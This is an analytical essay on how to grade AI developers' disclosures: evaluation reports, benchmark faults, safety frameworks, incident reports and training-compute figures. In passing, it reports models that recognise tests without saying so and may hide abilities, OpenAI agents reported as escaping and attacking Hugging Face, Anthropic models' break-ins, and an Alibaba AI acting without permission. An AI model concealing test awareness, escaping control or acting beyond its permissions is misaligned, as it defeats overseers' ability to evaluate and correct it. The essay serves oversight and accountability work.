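Counting how often a model says it might be in a test isn't enough to show how often it recognizes one. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model voiced this suspicion less than its predecessor. Anthropic cautioned that the improvement was hard to interpret, because further analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Thezvi predicts that later models will get better at spotting tests and mention it less, but he agrees with Anthropic that this isn't distorting the results much yet.

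A rubric for this risk area should therefore not give credit solely because a model rarely states that it suspects a test. The developer should also explain how it looked for unstated awareness, and report whether the model behaved differently when the scenario was more realistic or when researchers suppressed its awareness. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use would also help. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties", and a grader would need this kind of evidence before giving that conclusion full marks.

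Some of STREAM's criteria fit poorly here. It's hard to imagine a useful human baseline for whether a model tries to escape oversight, though under STREAM a developer can explain why it has none. The criterion on results that would have changed the conclusion matters more here, because almost any odd behaviour can be explained away afterwards as confusion or role-play.

### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

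Under STREAM, a developer must give the affiliations of the people who designed a test or graded its answers, but need not explain how it chose an outside evaluator or what it paid. ISED's minimum list of things to report includes possible conflicts of interest, and *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a template for any kind of AI evaluation. The template covers who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. It also requires the evaluators to give their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

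Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine items, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25), and worst on integrity, which covers how evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports disclosed anything about integrity, and none did so comprehensively. Outside evaluators were no better than developers. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government AI institutes all scored zero on integrity, even though independence is a large part of these evaluators' appeal.

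Audit Cards are broader than STREAM but much less precise. Very different reports could score 1 for method, and the average scores of Google's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. The AI Safety Index is even less precise in its risk assessment domain, where the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sums up reporting with labels such as "moderate level of detail". Graders would probably use Audit Cards best by adding their questions about access, selection and payment to STREAM's technical ones.

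*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that experts can't read every report. It describes software that combines existing databases into a record for each published result. The software flags missing settings and scores that aren't comparable, shows how complete the documentation is, and separates developers' own results from outsiders'. It also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is actually its accuracy on one part of the MATH-500 benchmark.

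The system covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, so it can show patterns that a close reading of three reports can't. Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outsider reported a result, the outsiders provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party reported results. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold about half the time.

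These figures are more useful for describing the field than for grading one company. A blank may mean that the developer published nothing, or that the databases missed it, which the transparency index's experience with its AI search agent suggests happens often. *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the EvalEval Coalition's introduction to the project, treats a blank as "a claim not made", not as an error. The coalition's guide for readers sensibly advises treating a low completeness figure as a sign that claims are hard to verify, but a grader who wants to deduct points should check the original report first. Evaluation Cards also cover AI benchmarks in general, so they have nothing like STREAM's questions about who might misuse a model and what score would be alarming.

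### Full marks for a faulty test

The main objection to this kind of scoring is that a developer can report a bad test well. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests are badly flawed, provided that it gives outside reviewers enough information to find the flaws. Audit Cards have the same limit, and a report that admits it had no review and justifies this gets the full two points for review.

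SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, shows how serious faults in a benchmark can be. Developers had widely published scores on it, and people had already checked the problems, which is why it is called "Verified". In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

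A developer could have reported its SWE-bench score with the model version, the number of attempts, a confidence interval and an account of the quality checks without revealing either fault. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which questions are on the test, but not for errors in marking the answers. Having seen the problems raises a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. Rejecting correct solutions is the worse fault in a dangerous capability evaluation, because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

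Biology tests have similar problems. McCaslin and colleagues cite research suggesting that scores on several benchmarks have levelled off well below 100% partly because of errors in the questions or answers. One of these benchmarks is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Google used to test Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Graders can catch some of this if the rubric requires developers to report what they checked. STREAM gives full credit for describing how someone reviewed the answer key, but it would be more useful to report how many of the model's failures a person read and how many turned out to be the test's fault. OpenAI found the SWE-bench faults by looking at problems that models often failed, and any developer can do the same with a sample of its own results. Testing for questions that the model saw in training, which STREAM currently counts only towards full credit,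 should also be a minimum requirement.

Graders could also cap the marks for any result from a benchmark that a named public audit has found faulty, unless the developer discusses the fault. This would work for SWE-bench but not for Anthropic's 33 private questions, which outsiders can't audit. Only an expert who has seen the questions can properly check a private test. Outside evaluators such as SecureBio, which publishes its own assessments of models before release, can sometimes provide such an expert.

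Graders should mark the quality of a test separately from the quality of its reporting. If the two are averaged, a faulty test with excellent documentation gets the same middling mark as a good test that the developer barely described, although the first needs replacing and the second only needs a few more paragraphs. The mark for the test should also carry a date. Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to state in advance what would make their findings obsolete, such as further training of the model. Evaluators should also include the discovery of a fault in the benchmark. For example, graders who had praised a SWE-bench result in January 2026 would have had to review it by March.

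## Scoring safety frameworks, risk reports and incident reports

Unlike a test result, which describes something already measured, a safety framework consists mostly of promises. A grader has to judge how firm each promise is, and can only find out later whether the developer kept it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the French risk-management nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

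### From a passage to a percentage

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Dimension | What the graders look for | Median | Best company | Best marks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers, a search for unknown ones, and accounts of how harm could come about | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the company will accept, and thresholds that trigger safeguards | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
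| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and continued monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Each criterion has a checklist, and the graders choose one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A mark of 0% means the company doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject reasonably well but leaves important gaps.

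One criterion requires a company to define, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% for setting a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% because it wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term.

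Meta's 75% adds only 1.75 points to its overall score of 21%. It is averaged with two equally weighted criteria that require companies to put probabilities on the risk they accept. Meta got 10% and 0% on those, so its average for defining acceptable risk is 28%, and further weights reduce its contribution to the total. No company did better than Meta on the two probability criteria. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a reader can't tell whether it would release a model with a 1% chance of causing that.

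Stelling and colleagues admit that their standard is aspirational, so 34% is not equivalent to a failing exam mark. They also calculated that a company matching the best mark on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that most companies could promise much more than they do. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the five that lead in capabilities, and such companies may face less pressure to do what they promised. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, helped by a promise of annual external audits. The marks may still be fair, but SaferAI, which was involved in the grading, discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

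Small differences in these scores mean little. One researcher gave the first marks for three of the dimensions, another did governance, and two more reviewed everything. Unlike the transparency index's graders, they didn't mark independently and then compare, so there is no agreement rate. According to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% and Meta 22% in July 2025, one point more than each got in the later study. Anthropic's policy had probably not changed in between, so its one-point drop probably came from the graders. The difference between Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 33% is therefore too small to rank one above the other.

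MLex also reports that Meta's score had risen from 14% a year earlier, but SaferAI changed its method during that time. In 2024 it counted every public document, including model reports, while Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the July 2025 round as a review of frameworks alone. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose index uses SaferAI's indicators. The percentages here are for the 2025 frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

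### Sharing results, and letting outsiders publish theirs

In SaferAI's item on the transparency of evaluation results, a promise to share results with the public and the authorities counts for 85% of the score, and a promise to let outside evaluators report independently, without the company suppressing their findings, counts for 15%. Anthropic scores 77% on the whole item, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%. All 12 companies score zero on the second promise.

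Anthropic did best because it promised to give summaries to the public, its staff and its board, and to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection. Google DeepMind only "aims" to tell the authorities about a dangerous model and doesn't promise to publish results. It does publish them in practice, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but SaferAI grades what companies promise.

Similarly, the twelve zeros don't show that any company has suppressed an outside finding. A company could also have a contract that guarantees an evaluator's freedom to publish, which SaferAI's method doesn't count. Still, a promise to let evaluators publish freely deserves much more weight than SaferAI gives it. A company that made the promise in full would gain less than 0.2 points out of 100 overall. A grader could reasonably cap the whole item at 50% until the company gives up the power to block findings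 it dislikes.

### A promise withdrawn

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this pledge and the later revisions. By version 2.2, the policy included an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% on pausing.

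Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and dropped the company's pledge to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic also introduced risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months whether or not it has released a new model. They explain how it decided whether to continue developing and deploying its models, and the policy provides for outside review.

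Version 3.0 would score higher than version 2.2 on a rubric for disclosure, because the public now learns more, and more often, but lower on a rubric for commitment, which measures what Anthropic must do if its models become too dangerous. SaferAI's rubric covers both, so its total could hide the change. The new marks below are invented for illustration, but the old marks and the weights are SaferAI's.

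| Criterion | Share of total | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 (invented) | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing accounts of how harm could come about | 4% | 25% | 50% | +1.0 |
| Outside validation of those accounts | 2% | 50% | 75% | +0.5 |
| Pausing if safeguards fall short | 3.25% | 50% | 0% | −1.6 |

A zero for pausing would lower Anthropic's overall score by only 0.1 points. Two modest improvements in disclosure would almost make up for that, even though many people would consider the pledge to pause the most important sentence in the policy.

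Something similar happened to a real grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+ before the change. In summer 2026 the institute's reviewers raised it to a B-, although one of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also had a separate compliance document from Anthropic, so the higher grade doesn't prove that risk reports outweighed the lost pledge. Someone who saw only the two grades would think Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

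Graders should therefore list withdrawn promises separately, with the date and the company's reason. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened several promises without clearly explaining why. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as accelerating AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with "historical rates", and replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Anthropic published long explanations of its change, so it deserves a better disclosure mark than xAI, although those explanations don't restore the commitment.

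Rankings are particularly bad at showing this kind of retreat. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. If four companies weaken the same promise, their ranking may not change, so a grader needs a fixed standard and a record of earlier grades.

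A grade for a framework also needs to name the version it covers, because frameworks change faster than the grades. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework took effect on April 2, and the institute's reviewers graded version 3.2, from the end of that month. Axios reported their findings on July 7, and version 3.4 took effect the next day.

### Vague promises and precise ones

Precise commitments are easier to break than vague ones, such as a promise to act "as appropriate", so companies that publish precise thresholds take a greater risk. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded them on tests of cyber capabilities. The final framework, published in August 2025, had no such thresholds. California's penalties for developers that break their own frameworks add to the risk of being precise. A grader who penalises broken commitments might therefore encourage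 companies to stop making clear ones.

Stelling and colleagues reply that liability is part of the point, since these documents are supposed to make companies accountable. That is a good answer for the public, but it won't persuade a company's lawyers. SaferAI also penalizes vague wording, giving lower marks for "may" than for "will", but the graders don't always apply this rule strictly. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" and got 50% on pausing, the same mark as OpenAI, which committed to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds.

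A better argument for vagueness is that nobody yet knows which thresholds are right. A company that commits to a bad threshold may distort its own risk assessments to avoid triggering it. But a company can set precise thresholds and still revise them if it publishes each change with a reason. On some criteria, SaferAI also accepts outside checks in place of firm public promises. This seems a sensible compromise, because an auditor can find out what a company did even if the company left itself room to choose. The audit has to be broad enough, however. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's outside reviews covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could show that Anthropic had followed its process but not that the process had worked.

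A score based only on a company's safety framework can miss whether the company keeps its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although it had committed to share its test results. It still got 75% from SaferAI for reporting on its risks, because that mark depends only on the framework. Rankings also depend on which documents are graded. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers safety practices more widely, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

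A grader who checks whether companies keep their promises has to choose the denominator carefully, because dividing by the number of promises made can reward vagueness. Suppose a framework must cover ten topics, as New York's law requires. One developer makes a precise promise on all ten and keeps eight. Another makes two precise promises, keeps both, and writes "as appropriate" on everything else. The vague developer scores higher as a share of promises made, 100% to 80%, but the precise developer scores higher as a share of topics, 80% to 20%. A grader who thinks a broken promise is worse than none could deduct a point for each broken promise, and the precise developer would still lead by 60% to 20%.

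Counting kept promises only works for promises that outsiders can check. They can see whether a model report came out on time, but not whether a company restricted access to its model weights. Graders should mark promises they can't check as unverified and not count them as kept, so that companies can't collect points just by making them.

### Risk reports

Risk reports can supply some of the missing evidence about practice, but they are mostly judgements. A grader without inside access can't tell whether those judgements are right, but can check whether the company made a definite claim and gave readers enough information to dispute it. The following rubric is one way to check this, with up to two points for each item.

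| Item | One point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A stated level of risk for each danger, and the models it covers | A probability and a size of harm, with the reasoning behind both |
| Evidence | The tests and safeguards that support the claim | What results would have led to a different conclusion |
| Uncertainty | The main assumptions and gaps | How the conclusion would change if an assumption failed |
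| Outside review | Who the reviewers were and what they could see | Their full report, including any disagreement with the company |

SaferAI suggests stating the claim as, for example, a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A company that only writes "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. But numbers are easy to make up, so a probability given without support shouldn't earn the second point.

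The evidence a company needs depends on its argument. The company might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Low scores on a well-run virology test support the claim that a model lacks the ability, but showing that safeguards work requires results from serious attempts to break them. If a company changes its argument from one report to the next, for example because its model has started to pass the tests, it should have to provide evidence for the new argument.

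Judging by their frameworks, companies will probably score worst on uncertainty. Measures against loss of control depend on assumptions, for example that a model isn't hiding its abilities during tests. SaferAI gave ten of the 12 companies 10% or less for stating such assumptions. Google DeepMind got the highest score, 50%, for acknowledging that its measures depend on assumptions, though it didn't list them for each measure.

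Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework has sections on how the company selects outside reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain, so a grader can compare each risk report with Anthropic's own rules. Graders should check when the review was completed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and a review completed that late can't affect the decision to start using the model internally. Graders should also check whether the reviewers assessed the conclusion or only the procedure.

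### Incident reports

A fairer grade for each incident report would depend on how quickly the company disclosed the incident, how well it explained the cause and extent, and what it did afterwards. Counting incidents would penalize companies that search their records carefully, since they will find more. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already give some credit for a company's response. They noted that Alibaba Cloud had "properly addressed" an incident in which its AI acted without permission.

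Time to disclosure needs two measurements, one from the incident to its discovery and one from discovery to publication. Anthropic took months to notice its models' break-ins but disclosed them in the month it found them. A single figure of several months would hide the fact that its monitoring was poor but its disclosure was fairly quick. New York's 72-hour limit for reports to its regulator is also a reasonable target for a first public notice, if the company can correct that notice later.

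OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack shows how the scoring could work, with up to two points for each item. The facts come from NPR's reporting on the later investigations.

| Item | Needed for two points | What is known | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Discovery and disclosure within days | OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, but its agents had been escaping for several months | 1 |
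| Cause and extent | An explanation that holds up | OpenAI reported the escape and the attack, but badly understated their scale | 1 |
| Remedy | Specific changes, with evidence that they work | OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate | 1 |

OpenAI's score of three out of six is too high if, as independent researchers allege, it kept quiet about other incidents. In that case, it should get zero for time. The one point for remedy is also debatable, because an investigation finds problems but doesn't fix them. A second point for remedy would require evidence that OpenAI's changes had stopped further escapes.

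In July the same account would probably have earned two points for cause and extent, so marks for incident reports should stay provisional until outsiders have had time to investigate. A company that finds and corrects its own mistake before outsiders do should get back some of the points it loses. Otherwise it would score higher by leaving the mistake uncorrected.

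## Scoring compute disclosures

Compute figures are easier to check than risk reports, which are mostly judgement. If a developer publishes enough about how it trained a model, outsiders can check its compute figure with simple arithmetic. Few developers do, and those that do often differ in what they count.

### What developers can disclose

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index has nine indicators on computing power and its environmental impact, and a tenth, in another group, on what the model cost to build.

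| Indicator | What it tells a reader | Companies that met it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | How large the run was, and which laws might apply | 2: IBM, Writer |
| Compute including research and development | What the whole project took, with experiments | 2: IBM, Writer |
| Duration of the final run | How long the chips were busy | 3: IBM, Writer, DeepSeek |
| Type and number of chips | With the duration, enough for a rough estimate of compute | 4: IBM, Writer, DeepSeek, AI21 Labs |
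| Compute provider | Whose data centres the developer depends on | 9 |
| Energy | Electricity used in training | 2: IBM, Writer |
| Carbon emissions | Climate effect of training | 3: IBM, Writer, Meta |
| Water | Clean water used in training | 2: IBM, Writer |
| Internal allocation | Which teams got the computing power | 3: IBM, Writer, DeepSeek |
| Model cost | What the developer spent | 2: IBM, Writer |

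Wan and colleagues state most of these counts. The counts for duration, chips, carbon and allocation follow from their company totals and descriptions, and AI21 Labs' point for chips is an inference.

IBM and Writer each earned all nine compute points. The other 11 companies earned 12 between them, seven of which were for naming the compute provider. Six of the seven companies that earned this point run their own clusters, so naming the provider disclosed very little. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned no compute points.

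Ten companies disclosed no key environmental information: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Some developers instead publish the footprint of one typical exchange with a chatbot. Wan and colleagues point out that this figure excludes training and can't be turned into a total without the number of exchanges.

Meta's carbon disclosure for Llama 4 shows why a grader should ask how a company calculated its figure. Meta estimated 1,999 tonnes of emissions based on the electricity grids where it trained the model, and zero tonnes after counting its clean energy purchases. Both figures follow recognised accounting methods. An energy figure doesn't depend on which method a company chooses, and although Meta didn't get the energy point, a reader can estimate its energy use. Meta reported 7.38 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running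 for an hour) on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours. The 1,999-tonne estimate therefore implies 0.39 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, close to the American average, so Meta's figures are at least consistent with each other.

A developer that discloses only the cost of its final training run may leave out most of what it spent. IBM spent $10 million: $4 million on processing data, $2 million on searching for good training settings, $2 million on the final pre-training run, and $2 million on post-training and related experiments. Writer spent $7–8 million, including about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research and development. Wan and colleagues put the final run at about 20% of the total for IBM and 80% for Writer. If each company had published only the cost of its final run, Writer's project would have looked three times as expensive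 as IBM's, even though it cost less overall.

None of the ten indicators covers how a developer divides its computing power between training new models, serving users, research and safety work. The allocation indicator comes closest, but it covers only the teams that build and release the model. The share used to serve users would show how much capacity a developer could switch to training if it wanted to move faster. The research share would help readers interpret claims about automation, such as Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads. The safety share would be the most interesting, but also the easiest to inflate, because much work makes a model both safer and more useful.

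### Two ways to estimate training compute

If a developer doesn't publish its training compute, outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model and its training data:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

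The other method starts from the hardware:

*training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation*

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training calculations. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from each other.

Llama 3.1 405B is a good model to practise on because Meta published far more about it than developers usually do. It is old, but the calculation hasn't changed. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, the model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Utilisation ranged from 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second for this kind of arithmetic. People usually put the training time at 30.8 million GPU-hours and attribute that figure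 to Meta's model card. With all 16,384 chips running, that would take about 78 days.

| Method | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 38% utilisation | 30.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.38 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 41% utilisation | The same, × 0.41 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 43% utilisation | The same, × 0.43 | 4.7 × 10^25 |

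The hardware estimates are 10% to 24% higher than the estimate from parameters and tokens. Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 matches the estimate from parameters and tokens almost exactly. But Meta probably used much the same formula, so the match isn't independent confirmation, and the hardware estimates are a better check.

Several things could explain the gap. GPU-hours may include time when the chips were doing nothing useful, and the Llama team logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone. If the whole gap were lost time, average utilisation would have been about 35%. Meta also trained the model further after the main run to handle longer texts, and the 15.6 trillion tokens probably don't include that stage.

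The formula also undercounts compute, especially on long texts, because it omits the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For a model with Llama's dimensions, this work adds roughly 4% to the formula's estimate at 8,192 tokens, the length used in the main run, and about 67% at 131,072 tokens, the length used in the later stage.

An error of about 20% is good for this kind of estimate, but achieving it required knowing the model's size, the amount of data, the type of chip, the hours and the utilisation. Outsiders rarely have all five. Stanford CRFM notes that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing for information about the model itself. That group of indicators includes model size, so an outsider has to guess at least one input to the formula for these companies' models.

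### Why two figures may not be comparable

Llama 3.1 405B is also an easy case because it is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. If a model has 400 billion parameters but only 20 billion are active for each token, putting the total into the formula overestimates its compute by a factor of 20. A developer that publishes the size of such a model should give both the total and active parameter counts.

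Reinforcement learning causes errors in the other direction. In this stage, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the results. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six. If the developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, each token it trains on takes 26 operations per parameter (ten times two, plus six), more than four times what the standard formula gives. Chips also tend to have lower utilisation when generating text, so the hardware method needs a separate utilisation figure for this stage.

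Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, can also take compute that goes unreported. A 405-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, slightly more than the 7 × 10^23 or so needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. A developer could therefore use more compute to write part of the training data than to train the model, and report only the training run.

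In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and it is unclear whether the smaller model's compute should include the teacher's training. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models in post-training. Including the 405B model's training would raise the compute figure for the 8-billion-parameter model more than fiftyfold.

Compute used in failed runs is hard to see from outside. If a developer trains a model halfway, finds a fault and starts again, the final run is the same size as if nothing had gone wrong, but the project has used 50% more compute. Only a figure that covers research and development would include the extra compute.

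### What to count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) sets out seven principles for counting compute consistently. The paper addresses regulators, but graders face most of the same choices.

| Principle | Reason |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system | Stops developers leaving out teachers, data work or abandoned runs |
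| Exclude free, openly available resources made earlier | Their records are often poor, and anyone can use them |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | Avoids discouraging safety work |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Exact figures aren't always available |
| Require an itemised report that others can audit | Makes developers justify estimates and exclusions |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Makes it harder to stay under the limit by shifting spending |
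| Update the standards regularly | Technology changes |

Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned about what they call the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from a stronger "teacher" model, DeepSeek's R1. The widely quoted cost of $6 million for V3 excludes R1's training, which made the project look much cheaper than it was. They criticise earlier guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum for allowing such omissions, whereas the European Commission's draft guidelines would count teacher models. The Forum's industry ties may explain its narrower count. Casper and colleagues aren't disinterested either, since Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute and the other two had fellowships from it.

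Counting all compute makes sense for measuring the resources a project used, but it works less well for measuring how dangerous a model is. The count for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model would include the compute of its 405-billion-parameter teacher, which would put the small model above thresholds meant for the most capable models. An outside company that later distilled the same teacher could exclude the teacher's compute because Meta had released the model openly. Meta might not be able to, since Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to count a developer's own recent open releases. The same small model could therefore have two very different figures, depending on who made it. A disclosure that lists the student's and the teacher's compute separately would serve both purposes.

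The exclusion for safety work is also awkward for a grader, because readers of a public disclosure want to know how much compute went to safety. The exclusion makes sense in a law, where a developer shouldn't cross a threshold because it tested its model more carefully. The best solution is to list safety work on its own line and leave it out of the legal total. Developers would still be tempted to call ordinary improvements safety work. Casper and colleagues would make them justify each exclusion in an auditable report, which should help if someone reads the justifications.

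Their itemised report would describe each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing, explain any estimates or exclusions, and show the calculation. It could include a lot that competitors would like to see, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that even sending it to a regulator carries a security risk. It seems more realistic to ask developers to publish the totals and give the full report to someone they trust.

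### A scale for compute figures

A yes/no indicator gives Meta's disclosure of 7.38 million GPU-hours for Llama 4 the same score as no disclosure. If each chip ran at about 400 trillion useful operations per second, the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1 405B, those hours imply roughly 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The speed is a guess and the hours seem to cover more than one model, but the estimate is much more useful than having no figure. The following scale would give partial credit for such disclosures.

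| Points | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| 0 | No figure, or only a phrase such as "large-scale training" |
| 1 | Some inputs for an estimate, such as the type of chip and total chip-hours, or only an upper or lower limit |
| 2 | A figure for training compute |
| 3 | The figure, with an explanation of which activities it covers and whether it comes from a formula or hardware records |
| 4 | All of that, with an error range and the reasons for it |

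Llama 3.1 405B would get three points, the newer Llama 4 would get one, and Google's Gemini 2.5 would get zero. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta published a pre-training compute figure and enough detail for outsiders to repeat the calculation, but no error range.

Graders shouldn't reward a narrow range more than a wide one, or developers will claim precision they don't have. But a range can be too wide to be useful. In 2024 AI21 Labs put its model's carbon emissions at between 2 and 300 tonnes. That range may have been honest, but it should get full marks only if the company explains why it is so wide.

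The scale should apply separately to the final run and to the whole project, because in a combined score a good figure for the run could hide the lack of one for everything else. The split of compute between training, serving, research and safety also needs its own score. A developer could get one point for naming the largest use, two for rounded percentages, and three for percentages with a definition of each category, since "10% on safety" could otherwise include almost anything.

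A grader should also record whether outsiders can reproduce the compute figure. If they can, a difference of up to about 25% between the two methods is no cause for suspicion, judging by Llama 3.1 405B. If the methods differ by a factor of three, the developer has probably left something out or made a mistake, and the grader should ask the developer to explain before awarding more than one point.

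### Legal thresholds and the public record

Compute matters under the law, even though model reports rarely include it. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which Casper and colleagues quote, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. New York's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds by either method.

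For a model closer to New York's threshold, the choice of method could determine which side it falls on. If the parameter formula gave 9 × 10^25, the model would be below the threshold, but a hardware estimate 19% higher would put it above. A developer near a threshold has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

A model's compute figure doesn't automatically become public when it crosses a legal threshold, even in the EU, where developers must record it for the authorities. The public may therefore learn that a law covers a model without learning how far above the threshold it is.

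Of the eight companies in the 2025 index whose flagship models had closed weights, only Writer voluntarily disclosed the compute used for its final training run. The index covers models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show whether anyone has published a figure for a closed frontier model released in 2026.

The usual substitute for disclosure is an estimate from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models and their training compute. Using these estimates, Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. A reader who finds an Epoch figure for a closed 2026 model should check whether it comes from the developer or from Epoch's own assumptions. Graders shouldn't give a developer points for an outsider's estimate.

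Company accounts can sometimes fill part of the gap. Epoch AI compared spending on final training runs with spending on all research and development compute at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, following a method it had used for OpenAI. Because developers pay for compute months before they release a model, it matched the companies' reported compute spending to models released about a quarter later. For MiniMax, it compared spending from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 with the models released in 2025. It then converted the operations in each final run into dollars. The time lag and the price of compute are both assumptions, so the result is rougher than a developer's own records would be, but model reports almost never include this comparison.

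### The case for secrecy

OpenAI openly stopped disclosing compute. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* recounts that the company's report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute. Anthropic gave the 2025 index team its usual reply that the information was "proprietary", without explaining how a competitor would use it.

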